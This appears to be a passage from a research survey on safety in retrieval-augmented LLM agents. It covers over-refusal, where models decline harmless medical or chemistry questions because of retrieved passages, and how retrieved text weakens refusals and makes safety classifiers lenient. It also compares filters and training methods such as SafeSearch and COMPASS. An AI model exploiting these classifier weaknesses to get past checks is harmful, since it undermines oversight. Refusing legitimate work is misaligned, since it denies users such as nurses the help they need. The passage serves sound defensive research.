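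Reasoning models' refusals also depend on the chain of thought they write before answering. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse refusals in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model by changing its internal state. They succeeded in 39% of cases when they kept the original chain of thought and in 94% when the model wrote a new one under the changed state. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing a single direction separates refusal from a model's general abilities less cleanly in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. A retrieved passage could therefore weaken a reasoning model's refusal by changing its chain of thought, and measuring one internal direction could miss this effect.

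## Training and filters meant to preserve refusals

A relevant page can weaken a refusal even when the page is harmless, so removing harmful pages from the retrieval store isn't enough. Developers can also train the model to keep refusing harmful requests while it searches, and add safety classifiers that block harmful requests, pages or answers.

### What a classifier can see at each point

A classifier can act at five points between the question and the answer.

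| What it reads | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | An openly harmful aim | Harmful material in the documents, or an aim the user doesn't state |
| The model's search query | A search for dangerous information | A harmful answer the model writes from memory |
| A retrieved passage | Dangerous instructions in a document | A harmless passage that the model puts to harmful use |
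| The request and passages together | A harmful combination of the two | A harmful request among a lot of harmless text |
| The finished answer | Harmful content from any source | Searches and other actions the model has already carried out |

Suppose again that someone asks the hospital assistant how to take opioids from a ward without being caught in an audit. The request reveals the aim, but the search query might be one that a pharmacist types every day. The rules on controlled drugs are ordinary guidance for staff, so neither access control nor redaction would remove them. A passage filter strict enough to block them would make the assistant useless to the pharmacy, much as a fairness filter can reject a report for describing the stereotypes it criticises. The harm becomes clear again only in the finished answer.

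### Filters, summaries and shorter passages

Nawal and colleagues tested several of these safeguards on their agents that open a given web page. They counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 3 out of 5. In the table, "added harm" is the share of harmful answers with a page minus the share without one. The filter results cover eight open models, and the other two rows cover six.

| Safeguard | Added harm before | Added harm after |
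|---|---|---|
| Filter on finished answers | 21.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 400-word summaries instead of full pages | 24.7 points | 16.6 points |
| Five short passages instead of full pages | 24.7 points | 23.2 points |

Each safeguard reduced the added harm without removing it, and the answer filter reduced it the most, by a wide margin. The filter used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to check the request and the answer together. It lowered the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% with a page and from 24.6% to 3.6% without one.

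The filter also wrongly flagged 21 to 25% of cases when the agent had opened a page, compared with 7 to 9% when there was no page. Every request in this test was harmful, so the wrongly flagged answers were presumably refusals or mild replies, and users would lose little if the filter blocked them. The test didn't measure how often the filter would block a good answer to an ordinary question.

Summaries removed only about a third of the added harm, probably because a faithful summary keeps the subject of the page, which seems to weaken refusals. Shorter passages removed hardly any of it, and two of the six models gave more harmful answers with them. The system chose the passages that best matched the harmful request, so it discarded only the least relevant text.

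Checking pages before the agent read them worked poorly. The classifier Llama Guard flagged only 39% of the pages that directly enabled a harmful act, and about a quarter of all pages. It flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests when it read them alone, but only 86.1% when it also read the page. It flagged none of 488 harmless pairs of request and page. The harmful requests state their aims openly, and the classifier would probably catch a smaller share of requests that don't.

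*SafeSearch* (2025) tested filters on an agent with 7 billion parameters. Without them, the agent gave harmful answers to 36.3% of the requests in the StrongREJECT collection. Blocking unsafe search queries lowered this to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 35.2%. An agent that can't search, or that receives only safe documents, can still give harmful answers from memory. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to filter queries and documents, and also found only partial protection.

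### When harmless passages change the safety label

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured directly how retrieved text affects safety classifiers. They ran each classifier on the same item with and without harmless passages and calculated

flip rate = items whose label changes / all items

If a classifier changes its label for 110 out of 1,000 requests, its flip rate is 11%. The flip rate is easy to compute because it doesn't require correct labels. But a flip can be either a new mistake or a correction, so the researchers also checked which way the labels changed.

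The researchers tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, as well as the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which they prompted to act as classifiers. Each item came with the five Wikipedia passages that BM25 ranked highest for the request. For the second column of the table, the classifiers judged answers that eight models had written with those passages. Only the text around the answer differed between the two versions.

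| | Classifying requests | Classifying answers |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 6,795 harmful requests | 54,179 answers |
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across classifiers | 3 to 24% | 5 to 15% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |

Because of the passages, the share of harmful requests that the classifiers missed rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on requests but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers, so an operator needs to test a classifier on the task it will perform.

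The passages made the classifiers more lenient, not just less accurate. On 1,569 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the passages flipped about 14% of the labels. Only a third of those flips were new mistakes, and most corrected a false alarm. She and colleagues suggest that the classifiers associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or that they choose "safe" when a complicated prompt makes their predictions uncertain.

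Adding a single passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and adding up to ten raised the rate only slightly for most classifiers. Random passages also caused flips, though on answers they caused slightly fewer than relevant passages did for four of the five classifiers. Replacing BM25 with a dense retriever lowered the rates but left a substantial number of flips.

Neither of the two fixes solved the problem. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points for requests and 1.5 points for answers. In about a fifth of cases, the smaller gpt-oss-20b used up its allowance of text before giving a verdict. Instructing the classifiers to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate for answers in all five classifiers and for requests in three. However, in four of the five, it also raised the share of request flips that were new mistakes.

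An operator can avoid these flips by giving the classifier only the user's question and the finished answer, without the passages. Harmful content taken from a document would still be visible in the answer.

### How SafeSearch trains a search agent

Reinforcement learning that rewards an agent only for correct answers can make it less safe. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that a Qwen model trained this way issued less safe queries than its instruction-tuned version at each of the first five searches. *SafeSearch* therefore trains on useful and harmful tasks together. Each round of training has five steps:

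1. Draw a task from a shuffled mix of 79,168 factual questions and 12,204 harmful requests.
2. Let the agent reason, search up to three times, read three passages per search and answer.
3. For a factual question, give a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.
4. For a harmful request, have a judge model rate the final answer and label each search query safe or unsafe.
5. Adjust the weights to make sessions with high rewards more likely, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

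Like most training on searches, SafeSearch leaves retrieved text out of the calculation. Apart from a small penalty for badly formatted output, the reward for a harmful request is

R = 0.5 × [F + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)]

Here F is the score of the final answer, which is −1.5 if the answer is unsafe. A safe answer scores from 1 to 4, with higher scores for more helpful answers, such as those that explain the law or suggest a legitimate alternative. Each v is +1 for a safe query, −3.5 for an unsafe one and 0 if the agent didn't search.

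If the agent makes one safe query and one unsafe query, then gives a safe answer with a helpfulness of 3, the reward is 0.5 × [3 + 0.01 × (1 − 3.15)], or about 1.49. With two safe queries, it would be about 1.51. With one safe and one unsafe query followed by an unsafe answer, it would be −0.76. The queries hardly change the total, but the training places each query's reward at the end of that query, so the agent gets feedback at the point where it chose what to search for.

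The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns show the share of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests. RRB is the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, and WildTeaming consists of prompts designed to defeat safety training. The last column shows correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions.

| System | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
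| Model without search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 19.7% |
| Agent, no extra training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 28.1% |
| Agent trained only for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 38.3% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 39.8% |
| SafeSearch, no query reward | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 37.7% |
| SafeSearch, no helpfulness scores | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 38.5% |
| SafeSearch, neither | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 37.0% |

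SafeSearch reduced harmful answers by 93 to 99% compared with training only for correct answers, with no measurable loss of factual accuracy. The agent also became safer than the original model without search. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the reduction was only 45 to 76%, and the agent still answered 48.9% of the WildTeaming prompts harmfully.

Removing the query reward from the full method raised the rate of harmful answers on all three sets. But the simplest version, which rewards only a safe final answer, was about as safe as the full method. Its safe answers were much less helpful, averaging 1.61 out of 4 on StrongREJECT compared with the full method's 2.65. So the query reward isn't necessary for safety, but it seems to let developers reward helpful answers without encouraging the agent to search for dangerous material.

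Much of the improvement may come from searching less. The agent trained only for correct answers searched on 68.6% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 4.9% for the SafeSearch agent. The results don't show how reliably the SafeSearch agent would refuse if relevant pages were already in its prompt, as they would be in a pipeline that always retrieves.

The scores may also overstate how well the method works. The same model, gpt-oss-20b, appears to have scored the agent in both training and testing, so the agent could have learned whatever earns high scores from that model. The training requests also came from WildTeaming, one of the three test sets, so the other two are better evidence that the training carries over to new kinds of requests. All the searches used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains less dangerous material than the open web.

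### Other training with documents and searches

*LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, tested more directly whether safety training needs to include documents. Its 17,000 training examples average 40,900 tokens. Some pair harmless documents with a harmful or misleading question, and in others part or all of the text is harmful. Training on these examples made open models safer on both long and short prompts.

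The researchers then removed the long documents but kept the same questions and safe answers, and mixed these with ordinary training on long texts. Safety on long prompts improved less than when the documents were included, which supports the idea that the prompts used in safety training need to resemble those the model will receive. However, models in the test chose among four prepared responses, and a model that picks the safe response might not write one itself.

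Shen and colleagues extend SafeSearch by training on other steps as well as queries and final answers. For each harmful request, their COMPASS software explores many possible search sessions, and a large model scores how likely each step is to lead to a harmful answer. COMPASS finds the first risky step and has the original model write a safer replacement. It then uses direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the replacement to the risky step, given the same history. It does the same for later risky steps and the final answer.

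COMPASS uses 8,000 factual questions and 2,000 harmful requests, about a ninth of SafeSearch's total, and the researchers report a good balance between safety and usefulness. Exploring and scoring the sessions also takes computing power, so using fewer examples may not reduce total computation proportionally.

Ordinary refusal training without documents can also help, but not reliably. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied the moment when a model decides whether to open a web page. They fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers, none involving a tool. They then counted how often each model opened a page for 296 other harmful requests.

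The rate fell most in Mistral Nemo 12B (61.5 points) and Hermes 3 (54.8 points), and less in Llama 3.1 8B (19.6 points). These three models still opened the page for 95 to 99% of harmless requests. Llama 3.2 3B also searched less for harmful requests, but its rate for harmless ones dropped to 81%. Two other models stopped opening pages for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B began repeating fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model once, with the same settings, so better settings might have avoided some of these failures.

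Keeping a model from searching doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Before this training, Mistral 7B opened the page for only 8% of the harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers from memory to 64.5% of the rest. A developer who counted only searches would have thought it the safest of the seven models.

Safety training for reasoning models has a similar gap. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Both gave only safe responses when a harmful request appeared whole in a long text. When they had to infer the harmful aim, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

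A model can refuse harmful requests without becoming worse at using documents. Among the five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested with the answer in the prompt, those that were more accurate on harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones (correlation −0.70). Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but Phi-4 had the highest accuracy on harmless questions and the lowest on harmful ones.

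### Refusing harmless questions

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse when it should answer. For example, a nurse might ask how to store morphine, and the retriever might return both the storage rules and a report describing how someone stole morphine. If the model refuses because of the report, the nurse doesn't get the answer, even though it is in the rules.

*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested how harmful passages affect models' refusals of harmless questions, using questions on medicine, chemistry, law, finance, cybersecurity and other subjects. Each question came with three, five or seven passages, and the researchers varied how many were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, but refused more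 often as the number of harmful ones rose. It refused chemistry questions most, followed by medical and legal ones.

Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and in some cases every passage was harmful and might not have answered the question. A response saying that the passages didn't contain the answer could count as a refusal, even though it wasn't made for safety reasons. The 53.4% is also an average over prompts that deliberately included many harmful passages, so it doesn't estimate how often a normal assistant would refuse.

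*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation of why models refuse harmless requests. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model learns to react to wording in those requests, including wording that also appears in harmless ones. A retrieved passage could bring the same wording into the prompt. This would explain how retrieval can cause both kinds of error even when the user's request stays the same. Relevant text gives the model material for answering a harmful request, while dangerous wording leads it to refuse a harmless one.

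Maskey and colleagues reduced refusals by editing the model's internal state as it wrote:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the state and α sets the strength of the edit. The direction v is the average state for harmless questions the model answered, minus the average for those it refused because of harmful passages. The edit lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions from 53.4% to 4.3% and Qwen's from 4.7% to zero.

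The researchers used part of the test set to choose the edit's strength and layer, so the method might work less well on new questions. They state that the edit preserves legitimate refusals, but their main results cover only harmless questions. Removing a model's general tendency to refuse would produce the same low refusal rates, so a developer would need to test the edited model on harmful requests before using it.

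### Harm prevented, answers lost and cost

The safeguards differ in their drawbacks as well as in how much harm they prevent. The researchers used different models and requests, so readers can't use the table to rank methods whose results are close.

| Safeguard | Harm prevented | Useful answers lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter | Flagged 97.1% of openly harmful requests | None on 488 trivia questions | One classifier call |
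| Answer filter | Cut added harm from 21.8 to 1.5 points | 21 to 25% wrongly flagged, all in reply to harmful requests | One classifier call, and the user waits for the check |
| Summaries | Cut added harm by about a third | Not reported | One model call per page |
| Shorter passages | Cut added harm by about 6% | Not reported | Very little |
| SafeSearch, 7B model | 93 to 99% fewer harmful answers than training for correct answers alone | No clear loss on factual questions | Retraining with about 91,000 tasks |
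| Refusal training without tools | 20 to 62 points fewer page openings in the three successful models | 1 to 5% of harmless page openings in those models, more in others | Fine-tuning on 160 examples |

For an operator who can't retrain the model, filters on the request and the answer are the best place to start. They prevented far more harm than changing the retrieved text, and neither has to process the retrieved passages. When Nawal and colleagues combined the answer filter with having the agent open the page before it received the harmful request, the added harm fell to 0.7 points.

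The figures for lost answers are the weakest part of the comparison because they come from trivia questions, which rarely mention drugs, weapons or crime. Good scores on them aren't evidence that a safeguard will let through questions from a toxicologist or a fraud investigator. A hospital would need to test its filters on real questions from its pharmacy, including questions that retrieve passages about thefts and overdoses.

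None of these studies tested a safeguard on the leading models of late 2026. The training experiments used open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The commercial models in the test of opening the page earlier were older ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the page for 21 to 44% of harmful requests and 93 to 99% of harmless ones, but the researchers did not retrain those models. Outsiders can add a filter to a commercial model, but only its developer can test whether retrieval-aware training would make it refuse more reliably.
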